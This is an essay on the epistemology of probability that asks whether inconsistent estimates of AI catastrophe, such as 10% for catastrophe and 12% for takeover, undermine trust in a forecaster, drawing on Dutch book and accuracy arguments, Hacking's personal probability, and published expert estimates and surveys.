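# Whether an inconsistent forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe deserves less trust

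## What coherence requires and why no forecaster achieves it

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters state these estimates publicly, and people often call them "p(doom)" informally. The same people also have opinions on related questions, such as when a given kind of AI will arrive and whether governments could control it. One person's estimates are often inconsistent with each other, and critics sometimes treat this as a reason to disregard the catastrophe estimate.

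Judging that move takes a little of the theory of credence. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70% sure that she switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 in that claim. A person's credences are coherent when they agree with the axioms of probability, and probabilism is the view that rational credences must be coherent. There are three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives in roughly this form:

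1. No credence is below 0.
2. A tautology, meaning a claim that logic alone makes true ("it will rain or it won't"), has a credence of 1.
3. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two separate credences.

A forecaster might publish a 10% probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent human loss of control by 2100, and a 12% probability that AI systems will permanently take control from humans by 2100. The first claim covers every permanent AI takeover, because humans would then have permanently lost control. It also covers catastrophes without a takeover, such as people using AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. The second claim therefore cannot be more likely than the first.

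C can come true with T or without it. These two cases exclude each other, so by the third axiom her credence in C should equal her credence in T plus her credence in C-without-T. Her numbers leave 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 for C-without-T, which the first axiom rules out. The same error can occur in any subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of a person who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. A reader can see that this is a mistake without knowing how many novels Eliot wrote.

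### Two arguments for obeying the axioms

The older argument is about betting and goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by a person's own credences, that together lose money whatever happens. Our forecaster has a credence of 12% in T, so she should think $12 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if T comes true. Her credence in C is 10%, so she should be equally content to charge $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if C comes true. If she buys the first ticket and sells the second, she starts $2 down and never gets it back. If T happens, she collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on the other. If C happens without T, she owes $100 and collects nothing.

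By a general theorem, whenever betting prices break the axioms, someone can construct a set of bets at those prices that guarantees one side a loss. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss when the prices obey the axioms.

The newer argument is based on accuracy instead of money. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the scores for several claims are added together. Suppose the forecaster had said 11% for both C and T. The table compares this pair of numbers with the original pair in each of the three possible futures, and also shows the result of the bets.

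| What happens by 2100 | Her net result on the two bets | Total Brier score at 10% and 12% | Total Brier score at 11% and 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, and therefore C | −$2 | 1.5844 | 1.5842 |
| C without T | −$102 | 0.8244 | 0.8042 |
| Neither | −$2 | 0.0244 | 0.0242 |

The coherent pair does better in every row, which also follows from a theorem. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set over the same claims scores strictly better however the world turns out, and no coherent set can be beaten in this way. The theorem holds for the Brier score and for every other continuous score on which a person with coherent credences always expects her own numbers to score best.

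Both arguments are weaker than they first look. She loses money only if she places the bets, and she can decline them. A generous or careless bookmaker could even take the opposite side of each bet and hand her a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". So the prospect of losing money cannot be what is wrong with incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the bets only make visible that she has put a higher price on the part than on the whole.

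Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects to the accuracy argument on different grounds, arguing that an accurate attitude is not always a rational one. Someone who has never heard of a proof of Fermat's last theorem would be accurate in believing it with full confidence, but would have no good reason to do so.

### Why nobody is coherent

Dogramaci's objection concerns the second axiom. Most statements of probabilism extend this axiom from simple tautologies to every logical truth, and some to every necessary truth, including those of mathematics. A coherent person would then be logically omniscient, meaning she would be certain of every logical truth and aware of every logical consequence of her beliefs.

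Leonard Savage, the American statistician who did much to build the theory of personal probability, saw this problem himself, and the philosopher Ian Hacking opened a 1967 paper with Savage's example. A person is offered a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of π is a 7. She has never seen that digit and has no reason to favour any of the ten candidates, so she values the ticket at ten cents. That seems sensible, but the definition of π already fixes the digit. The claim that it is a 7 either follows from what she knows about π or contradicts it, so her only coherent credence is 1 or 0, and ten cents is wrong either way. To comply with the theory she would have to compute the digit, which, as Savage noted, might well cost more than the prize.

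By the betting argument, a price of ten cents exposes her to a sure loss, because a bookmaker who has done the computation knows which side of the bet to take. If she instead guessed a credence of 0, she would have a nine in ten chance of hitting the coherent value. Yet her evidence supports ten cents, not 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cases of this kind to question whether a reasonable degree of confidence always matches the safest betting price.

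Ordinary life is full of unseen consequences like this one. *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Thomason, 2016) gives the example of encryption, whose security can depend on how hard it is for an eavesdropper to split a very large number into its two prime factors. The number completely determines its factors, but working them out can take longer than the expected life of the universe. No mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it is a logical truth. Where a procedure does exist, it soon becomes unmanageable. Directly checking the credences of someone with opinions on 40 interlocking claims would mean going through more than a trillion combinations of true and false.

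Forecasts about AI have hidden consequences too. Suppose the same forecaster also thinks that each year from 2027 to 2100 carries a 0.5% chance of C, provided C has not happened already. Over those 74 years, the chance compounds to about 31%, well above her 10%, but few people would notice this without a calculator. Like every other human forecaster, she is a bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited time, memory and computing power.

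Coherence may still be the right thing to aim at even if no one achieves it. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) defends unattainable ideals by comparing them with efficiency in cars. No engine is perfectly efficient, but a more efficient one is better, other things equal. The comparison makes sense because incoherence also comes in degrees. But one of the paper's own cases troubles Christensen. A logician proves a theorem, checks it several times, and then hears from a trusted colleague that a friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes unnoticed reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it. Even if the logician is immune and his proof is flawless, it would be unreasonable for him to remain completely certain of the theorem, yet coherence requires that certainty. Christensen thinks the same applies to everyday doubts, such as those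 raised by remembering mistakes in one's own accounts. If he is right, sensible people who know they make mistakes should be slightly incoherent.

Dogramaci goes further and argues that even a perfectly rational thinker need not be logically omniscient. He says that a rule such as "calculate faster" belongs to a theory of the ideal calculator, and that limits on memory and speed are not failures of reason. Starting with Hacking, philosophers have proposed weaker standards that a reasoner with such limits could meet, though Thomason thought in 2016 that nobody was close to an adequate solution.

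### Two different complaints

A critic who points to the 10% and the 12% may mean that the forecaster is irrational, in that she is wrong to hold both numbers. Or the critic may mean that her 10% is unreliable, in that estimates made the way she made it tend to be far from the truth. People move from the first complaint to the second without noticing, partly because "irrational" sounds like a judgment on everything a person thinks.

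If "irrational" just means "short of perfect coherence", the first complaint is true but nearly useless, because it applies to everyone who has ever stated a probability, including the critic. It has some force only if it means that she missed something she could have been expected to see. By that standard, the 10% and 12% look worse than the digit of π, because getting from T to C takes a single step of reasoning. But even if we agree that she is at fault, we still don't know what to do with the 10%.

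The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes two well-known cases in which reliability and good reasoning do not go together. In the first, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people judge that his belief is unjustified. In the second, an evil demon feeds people experiences exactly like ours, all of them false. Their beliefs are hopelessly unreliable, yet they seem to reason as well as we do.

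Philosophers dispute both verdicts. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, and some of them deny that the demon's victims are justified at all. We can assess the forecaster without a theory of justification, because blame for holding an inconsistent pair of estimates can clearly vary independently of the accuracy of one of them.

Suppose she worked on C for a year, built a careful model and arrived at 10%. Later an interviewer asks about takeover and she says 12% off the top of her head. It is fair to criticise her for not catching the inconsistency. But the mistake was in her interview answer, and it doesn't make the year of work any better or worse.

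Suppose instead that a long survey asks about C on its first page and T sixty questions later, in different wording and under time pressure. Hardly anyone would blame her for missing the link, but she has still given inconsistent answers on almost the same subject within an hour. If wording and fatigue can move her answers by a few points, her 10% might have been 7% or 14% on another day, so a reader has some reason to trust it less. The axioms can't settle how strong that reason is, because it depends on how people produce such numbers.

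Coherence doesn't guarantee reliability either. A forecaster who gives 90% to C and 80% to T is coherent, and so is one who gives 1% to C and 0.5% to T, but their estimates can't both be close to the truth.

The accuracy argument proves that the 10% and 12% pair is worse than a coherent alternative in every possible future. That guarantee covers her total score over both claims, so her score on C alone can get worse. If C never happens, moving from 10% to 11% makes that score slightly worse, 0.0121 against 0.0100. The theorem also doesn't determine how she should become coherent. She might decide that 12% for takeover was too high and cut it, leaving the catastrophe estimate at 10%. Or she might realise that she had been picturing only takeover and had forgotten about the pathogens, in which case her credence in C should go up, perhaps well past 12%.

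All this would matter less if we could wait and see. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 10% chance of rain. But C is a single event with a deadline in 2100. If it has not happened by then, the forecaster's 10% earns a score of 0.01, which is very good, and a forecast of 1% does better still, though either could have been badly wrong about the risk. If it has happened in the form of extinction, nobody will be left to do the scoring. Anyone deciding now how much to trust her number, that is, how much weight to give it when forming their own, has to rely on her reasons, her record on questions that have already resolved, and whether her numbers fit together. The last is by far the easiest to check, but the check depends on the two numbers answering the questions the critic thinks they answer.

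## Checking that a forecaster's numbers really conflict

The 10% and 12% estimates both cover the period to 2100, and the same person holds both at once. Published estimates are seldom this easy to compare. People give them in interviews, surveys and social media posts, sometimes years apart, and use "doom" for anything from a lasting dictatorship to human extinction. Before calling a forecaster incoherent, a critic has to show that the person held both estimates at the same time, that the estimates rest on the same assumptions, and that the two events overlap in the way the critic supposes. Several apparent conflicts in the public record disappear when critics check these points.

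### Takeover, mass death and a ruined future

On the "Bankless" podcast in 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10–20%. He then said that overall the chance might be closer to 50/50, Futurism reported. Anyone who took both numbers as his "p(doom)" would think he had contradicted himself.

The same year, Christiano published a longer list of estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 15% to a takeover by systems that humans build, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. The figures are consistent once we sort them into mutually exclusive outcomes.

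| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| No takeover, but most humans die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but some other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia | 15% |
| None of these (the remainder) | 54% |

The top two rows give the 22% for takeover, and the top four give the 46%. The 20% for mass death is spread across the rows, with 11 points inside the takeover rows and 9 outside, so adding it to the 22% would count those 11 points twice. The podcast numbers also fit, since 10–20% is about right for a takeover that kills most people and 50/50 for a ruined future of any kind. Even a reader who knew Christiano's work had got this wrong, and commented under the list that he had thought Christiano's figure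 was nearer 20% than 50%.

Some of the figures in the list are imprecisely defined. The 46% covers ten years, but the 7% for later takeovers has no time limit. When a reader asked about this, Christiano replied that he had not drawn the distinction and expects almost all of the takeover risk to fall within the ten years. He also uses the 9% for the death of most humans in one place and for extinction in another, which he admitted was imprecise. Neither ambiguity violates the probability axioms. He had warned that his numbers change from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

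A comment under the same list gives four probabilities that add up to 124% but don't conflict. They are 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for "fine" and 33% for "???". Probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 100%, so some of these outcomes must overlap. The last three figures add up to 100%, which suggests that takeover is part of doom, and the writer's reasoning confirms it. He reserves 33% for outcomes that fit none of the usual categories, which leaves 67%. He gives catastrophic misuse of AI a 10% chance, which comes to 6.7% when applied to that 67%. He thinks that solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend) is more likely to come before a takeover than after it, by 60 to 40. Dividing the remaining 60.3% in that ratio gives 36.2% for "fine" and 24.1% for takeover. Takeover and misuse together come to 30.8%, which he reports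 as 31%.

The 33% in that comment is for outcomes the writer cannot describe, and some of them may be catastrophes. His credence in a catastrophe of any kind could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 64%. If he told an interviewer next week that it was 45%, he would be consistent as long as a little over two fifths of the 33% was for catastrophes.

### Dates and conditions

Two estimates of the same event may cover different periods. The probability that something happens by a given date can only stay the same or rise as the date moves later. So a person can consistently give extinction 10% by 2036 and 50% with no time limit, but not 50% by 2036 and 10% with no time limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without its time scope and assumptions. It also warns against treating the collapse of civilisation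 as extinction, because people could survive a collapse.

News reports can easily change or omit the period a forecast covers. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, which runs to 2036. The article's summary instead says "this decade", which ends around 2030. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, so comparing the summary with Hubinger's other statements would test him on an estimate he never gave. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, but the article gives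 no period.

Sometimes the dates are clear and the estimates are surprising but consistent. According to another comment under Christiano's list, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. Together, these imply at least a 75% chance of extinction by 2050 if doom comes at all (9 divided by 12). The commenter finds this far too high. His own estimates, 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, give 17%. He disagrees with Buterin about AI and may be right about the future, but Buterin's estimates are coherent because 9% is less than 12%.

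Two estimates can also seem to conflict because someone has left out a condition. In the discussion of his list, Christiano gave a 50% chance of takeover by human-built systems if nobody makes any effort to avoid it. The unconditional figure in his list is 15%. These figures conflict only if he puts the chance of no effort above 30%, because that scenario alone would then contribute more than 15% to the total. Christiano clearly expects people to try, so the two figures are compatible. He added that takeover becomes 80–90% likely if the lack of effort continues indefinitely, and that "no effort" is so vague that he doubted it was a coherent thing to imagine. An interviewer who left out the conditions could quote him at 15%, 50% or 85% for what sounds like the same event.

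A forecaster may also have changed her mind. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This may sound more pessimistic than his 2023 figures, but the difference isn't evidence of incoherence, because the probability axioms in their basic form only apply to credences a person holds at the same time.

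### Rounded numbers and borrowed opinions

Rounding alone can make the parts disagree with the whole. Suppose a forecaster thinks two separate routes to catastrophe have a 2.6% chance each, for a total of 5.2%. She reports these as 3%, 3% and 5%, and a critic who adds up the parts gets 6%. A one-point gap between three rounded figures therefore doesn't show that her beliefs conflict. Rounding is a weaker excuse if she gives 10% to a broad claim and 12% to a narrower one. If she rounded both to the nearest whole number, her credence in the broader claim is below 10.5% and her credence in the narrower one is at least 11.5%. But people often say "10%" when they mean "about one in ten", and someone who uses it that way might accept 13% if pressed.

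People also differ in whether they report what their own reasoning suggests or what they believe after taking other people's opinions into account. A forecaster might reach 5% from her own reasoning while knowing that colleagues she respects average 25%. If she gives their view a quarter of the weight, her adjusted figure is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%. Both numbers are honest, but only the 10% is her credence. If she then gives an unadjusted 5% for catastrophe and an adjusted 8% for takeover, the two will seem to conflict, but her only mistake is not labeling them.

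### When the forecaster is a crowd

A median is the middle answer in a group, so a set of medians can describe beliefs that nobody in the group holds. Suppose three people with coherent views estimate the chances of AI takeover and of catastrophe without takeover. One says 2% and 20%, another 20% and 2%, and the third 4% and 4%. Their totals for catastrophe are 22%, 22% and 8%. The group medians are then 4% for takeover, 4% for catastrophe without takeover, and 22% for catastrophe overall. A single person who gave those three numbers would be badly incoherent, because the first two add up to only 8%.

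But if everyone in a group gives a narrower event no higher a probability than a broader one that contains it, the narrower event can't have the higher median. At least half the group puts the broader event at or below its median, and those people put the narrower event no higher than that. So the use of medians alone can't explain a higher median for the narrower event.

A well-known example comes from the surveys that AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run since 2016. The latest edition, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question, on the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Press accounts of the new edition give only pooled results for the three versions of that question,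 with a mean of 18.2% across 1,489 answers and 51% of respondents at 10% or higher. The comparison by wording comes from the previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which is based on answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023.

| Version of the question | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
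| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it, no date | 10% |

The control version describes a narrower event than the general one, because losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction. Yet its median was twice as high. Thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey* discusses the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

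No respondent contradicted themselves here, because nobody answered both versions. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the survey assigned each person one version at random. Random groups of several hundred should hold much the same views, so if the wording made no difference, the control version should have come out at 5% or lower. Chance could produce the gap, but the 2022 edition also had one question at 10% and the others at 5%, so it is more likely that the wording affected people's answers. Perhaps the control version gives readers a specific, vivid cause, while the general one leaves them to think of causes themselves. If the wording did have an effect, some researchers who got the general question would have given a higher number to the narrower one. But nobody knows which ones, and someone who saw both questions together might well have noticed the inconsistency.

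The effect of wording is also smaller than the doubled median suggests. Respondents favour round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There’s A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the study as finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave an estimate of around 10% or more, depending on the wording, a difference of about one respondent in ten. The article also calls the 5% a mean, although the mean for the general question was 16.2%. A reader who saw both figures in the press could easily think they conflict.

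Grace argues that the typical researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more, since a 5% risk within 100 years means at least a 5% risk for all time. By the same reasoning, answers to the control version imply a general risk of 10% or more, but people who answered the general version put it at 5%. Her conclusion still holds because the estimate was at least 5% in every version, but the exact figure depends on the wording. She acknowledges that experts often give inconsistent predictions when a question is framed differently.

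One gap in the new edition is much larger. Portfolio reports that researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. It is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer. The people who ran the survey say the reason is unclear, though differences in definition and framing may contribute. Some conflicts therefore remain after inspection, although this one is again in a group's estimates, not a single forecaster's.

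Sometimes a group's number is reported as the answer to a question its members weren't asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, reported 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say that this scenario best matched reality. The institute later corrected the report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is almost sure that progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of her colleagues to judge it rapid.

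### Questions to put to the forecaster

Most of these checks take a short conversation. The forecaster with the 10% and the 12% could answer six questions:

1. *What would have to happen for each claim to come true?* She may not count a takeover that leaves people safe and comfortable as a loss of control, in which case the 12% covers some futures that the 10% doesn't.
2. *By what date?* If she was thinking of this century for catastrophe and of all time for takeover, the numbers are compatible.
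3. *What are you assuming about regulation, safety work and the pace of development?* Her 12% may describe a world in which governments do nothing.
4. *Is this your own reckoning, or have you adjusted it for what others think?*
5. *How precise is the number?* A useful follow-up is whether she would object to a reader writing 13% in place of her 10%.
6. *When did you last think about each one, and do you hold both today?*

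The critic should ask the forecaster whether both numbers refer to the same event, date and assumptions before pointing out the apparent conflict, because once she knows about it she has a motive to decide that she meant something else. If she says they do and still stands by 10% and 12%, the numbers conflict.

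## Asking what the forecaster knew: Hacking's weaker standard

Even if the 10% and the 12% do conflict, the forecaster wasn't necessarily wrong to hold them, because she may never have considered them together. The philosopher Ian Hacking worked out what requirements probability theory could reasonably place on someone in her position in his 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which opens with Savage's remote digit of π. He kept the credences, the bets and the general form of the axioms, but changed what it means for something to be possible.

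### Possible as far as she knows

Hacking attaches credences to sentences rather than to the states of affairs they describe. "AI systems permanently take control from humans" and "humans permanently lose control to AI systems" describe the same future, so a forecaster could have only one credence here if credences attached to futures. On Hacking's view, she can give the two sentences different credences until she realises that they describe the same future.

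In the usual theory, a sentence is possible if logic allows it to be true. Hacking instead uses what he calls personal possibility: a sentence is possible for a person if that person doesn't know it to be false. "The digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 4" are both possible for someone who has never computed it, although mathematics rules out at least one of them.

Hacking uses "know" in a strict sense that he associates with examiners, who give marks only for the answers a student writes down, not for those the student could have reached with another minute's thought. In this sense, a person can know p and know that if p then q without knowing q, because they haven't put the two together. For example, someone can know that the pharmacy closes at noon on Saturdays, know that today is Saturday, and still set out for it at three o'clock.

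The axiom that no credence is below 0 can stay as it is. Hacking revises the other two:

1. If a person knows that a sentence is true, so that its negation is not possible for them, their credence in it should be 1.
2. If a person knows that two sentences are not both true, their credence that one or the other is true should equal the sum of their credences in the two.

The original axioms apply whenever logic settles the matter, even if no one has noticed, while Hacking's apply only when the person has noticed. The ten-cent ticket on the digit of π is therefore acceptable under his axioms. Its owner knows that exactly one of the ten candidates is correct, so her credences in them should add up to 1, and ten credences of 0.1 do. She doesn't have to know which candidate is correct.

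Hacking orders six theories by how much they demand, from one based on personal possibility to one that only God could satisfy. A theory in between could add a rule that anyone who knows p and "if p then q" also knows q. Hacking avoids such rules because they apply again to their own results, and a few rounds lead most of the way to the most demanding theory. The philosopher Daniel Garber later settled for a point in between, which keeps the logic of "and", "or" and "not" intact.

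Under the usual betting test, a person is incoherent if anyone could combine bets at that person's prices and be sure of winning. Hacking calls a person incoherent only if someone who knows no more than they do could be sure of winning. By this test, the woman with the ten-cent ticket is coherent, because a bookmaker would have to know the digit to be sure of beating her.

### What thinking costs

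Hacking holds that failing to think can be a mistake without being incoherent. This is his reply to the worry that his standard excuses laziness, since someone who never works anything out will never know that her credences conflict. Thinking is an action, and like any other it has benefits and drawbacks. Savage had asked whether the theory of personal probability could account for the effort of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

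Hacking's example is a question in binary arithmetic that a person can either guess at or calculate. A guess is worth 80 cents to him. Calculating is worth $2.40, minus 25 cents for each step. Six steps leave him with 90 cents, which is better than guessing, and seven leave him with 65 cents, which is worse. So he should calculate if the job takes six steps or fewer, and otherwise guess. If he guesses at a seven-step question and gets it wrong, he has done nothing irrational, even though the rules of arithmetic fixed the answer.

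The British statistician I. J. Good published a general theorem behind such cases, also in 1967. It applies to a person who will choose whatever looks best by her own credences and who revises those credences in the standard way. By her own reckoning, getting free information before she chooses never makes her choice worse on average, and makes it better if the information might change the choice. If getting the information takes time, effort or money, it is worth getting whenever the expected improvement outweighs them. Working out a consequence of one's own beliefs is one way of getting information, and it takes time and effort.

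Suppose a foundation relies on our forecaster's 10% when it decides whether to fund a safety programme that costs $11 million. The foundation values the programme at $1 million for each percentage point of catastrophe risk, so at 10% it declines. Now suppose that reconciling her numbers, which might take her an hour, would be equally likely to bring her to 8% or 12%. At 8% the foundation would still decline, but at 12% it would fund a programme worth $1 million more than it costs. The reconciliation is therefore worth $500,000 to the foundation on average.

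If the programme cost $40 million, no likely result would change the decision, and the hour would be worth nothing for this purpose. Even when the stakes are high, a check is worthwhile only if it could change what somebody does. With catastrophe estimates, though, checks that could do so often take very little time. Ten published estimates make 45 pairs, and looking at each pair for a minute takes less than an hour. Multiplying out her 0.5% a year takes a minute with a spreadsheet and shows a gap between 10% and 31%. But checking all the trillion combinations for 40 interlocking claims would never be worth the time.

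In the arithmetic example, the person who does the work also gets the benefit. A researcher filling in a survey gains almost nothing by making her answers consistent, so judged by her own interests she may be right to stop early. The people who use her answers gain more from consistency, and they can do much of the checking themselves. People also seldom know in advance how many steps a piece of reasoning will take. Estimating that number takes thought too, which may be the sort of problem that worried Savage.

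### Before and after someone points it out

Before the interviewer says anything, the forecaster knows what T (the takeover she puts at 12%) and C (the catastrophe she puts at 10%) mean, but she has not considered them together. She doesn't know, in the examiner's sense, that "T without C" is false, so that combination is possible for her. The second revised axiom therefore does not yet apply, and her estimates break no rule.

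The bets give the same result. If T happened without C, her two tickets would leave her $98 ahead. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can't rule this out either, so he can't be sure of winning.

Then the interviewer remarks that an AI takeover is itself a permanent loss of control. Now she knows that "T" and "not C" can't both be true. Her credence in "not C" is 90%, so by the second axiom her credence in "T or not C" should be 12% plus 90%, or 102%, but no credence can exceed 100%. If she still keeps both numbers, she is incoherent by Hacking's standard as well as the usual one. Hacking's standard doesn't settle whether the earlier slip counts as evidence against her 10%.

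A critic who uses this standard has to find out what the forecaster knew at the time, and the forecaster's own writing may show it. Christiano's published list includes the 22% for takeover in its 46% for a ruined future, so he plainly knew that one was part of the other. If he had given takeover the higher number, he could not have claimed he hadn't noticed. An offhand interview answer usually leaves no such record. Asking the forecaster afterwards doesn't help much either, because asking "do you count takeover as a catastrophe?" would tell her about the connection, so her answer may not show whether she had already made it.

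### Futures she has not ruled out

Hacking applied his idea to bets, but it also works for accuracy. The accuracy argument compares scores in every possible future, so someone has to decide which futures count as possible. If they are the futures she herself has not ruled out, they include T without C. In that future, her 10% and 12% have a total Brier score of 0.7844, against 0.8042 for 11% and 11%, so the pair of 11s no longer scores better in every future.

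In general, no other set of numbers does better in every future on the list exactly when a person's credences are a weighted average of the truth values in those futures. Her credences pass this test before the interviewer speaks. For example, weights of 10% on T and C together, 2% on T without C and 88% on neither give 12% for T and 10% for C. Once she strikes out T without C, every remaining future with T also has C, so no weights can give T a higher number than C.

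Under the same approach, she should then delete the future she has just ruled out and scale up her credences in the other three proportionally until they add up to 100%. The result depends on how she had divided her credence among the four futures, which her two published numbers don't determine. Here are three ways she could have divided it.

| T and C | T without C | C without T | Neither | New credence in C | New credence in T |
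|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 88% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 7% | 5% | 83% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| 0% | 12% | 10% | 78% | 11.4% | 0% |

Her catastrophe estimate hardly changes whichever division she started from, and most of the correction is to her takeover estimate. The bottom row covers an odd case where she had thought takeover and catastrophe would never occur together. The rule also assumes that she learned only one thing from the interviewer, that T without C is impossible. If the conversation also reminds her of the pathogens, her estimate of C could end up well above the table's figures.

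### Whether the standard asks for anything

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, call Hacking's principles "extremely weak". They repeat an objection that the philosopher Ellery Eells made in 1985, that a person counts as rational in Hacking's sense as long as he is unaware of his own incoherence. The standard therefore doesn't require anyone to notice even a blatant contradiction. Someone who gave rain a credence of 30% and "rain or snow" a credence of 20% would count as rational until he noticed the inconsistency.

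Dogramaci makes a stronger charge, that the standard rules nothing out, but his target is a close relative of Hacking's theory. The philosopher Robbie Williams proposed that a person's credences should fit with whatever she considers possible, whether or not she knows anything about it. Suppose she gives rain tomorrow a probability of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" 3/4. Dogramaci points out that we can always explain this by saying that she thinks it might both rain and snow. A similar explanation is available for any set of numbers, so nobody ever breaks the rule.

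Hacking's version is harder to escape because people can't decide for themselves what they know. A logic teacher who has proved a formula dozens of times knows that it is true, and if he gives it a credence of a half through inattention, he breaks the first revised axiom. For any formula, somebody may reasonably doubt it, but that doesn't mean everybody may doubt everything.

A person could still get around Hacking's standard by refusing to draw an awkward consequence, and so never knowing it. Dogramaci, who builds on Hacking, prevents this by replacing "knows" with "can know". A person can know what follows by a simple step from things they already know, but can't know Fermat's last theorem without a proof. He also limits the demand to claims the person is considering or ought to be considering. This limit comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind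 with pointless conclusions.

Dogramaci illustrates the limit with an example from Christensen. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near a grizzly cub. If she fails to conclude that she is in danger, her reasoning has gone wrong, because the conclusion is one easy step away and she ought to care about it. She has no similar obligation to work out the consequences of arithmetic.

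By this standard the forecaster was at fault before the interviewer said anything. She was considering both claims, since she gave a number for each, and one easy step shows that T can't happen without C. The owner of the ten-cent ticket on π is still not at fault. The 0.5% a year is harder to judge. Compounding it over 74 years is trivial with a spreadsheet but isn't a simple step for most people, and Dogramaci deliberately leaves "simple" undefined.

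Dogramaci also thinks that rules about which credences fit together at a given moment are incomplete, and adds rules about how to change them. The one that covers the forecaster's case applies to anyone who is considering two claims, can know that the first is true only if the second is, and has a lower credence in the second. On the basis of that knowledge, they must raise the lower credence or lower the higher one, whichever they choose, until their credence in the second claim is at least as high as in the first. If the forecaster cuts 12% to 10% because a colleague teased her about it, her numbers are coherent, but she hasn't reasoned her way to them and so hasn't followed the rule.

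### How many steps ahead

Skipper and Bjerring explain why it is risky to ask people to see whatever follows by a simple step. If a person must accept every obvious consequence of what they accept, they must also accept the obvious consequences of those consequences, and so on. Every proof in elementary logic breaks down into steps that are each obvious, so this modest demand becomes a demand for logical omniscience. Dogramaci also sees this danger and relies on Harman's limit to avoid it.

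Skipper and Bjerring instead describe a reasoner by a number n, the most steps of inference that person can carry out. When n is 0, the person can work out nothing, and as n grows without limit, they approach omniscience. Ordinary people are somewhere in between. The chain of inferences no longer continues indefinitely, because two conclusions that each take one step take two steps together, so a person limited to one step can reach either but not both.

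Skipper and Bjerring's main result is that if B follows from A within n steps, a person with a given credence in A can, by some reasoning of that length, come to have at least that credence in B. So a single step can take our forecaster from 12% credence in T to at least 12% in C. In the table above, C never got beyond 11.4%, because the rule behind the table throws out the future in which T happens without C. Skipper and Bjerring's model keeps that future and adds C to it.

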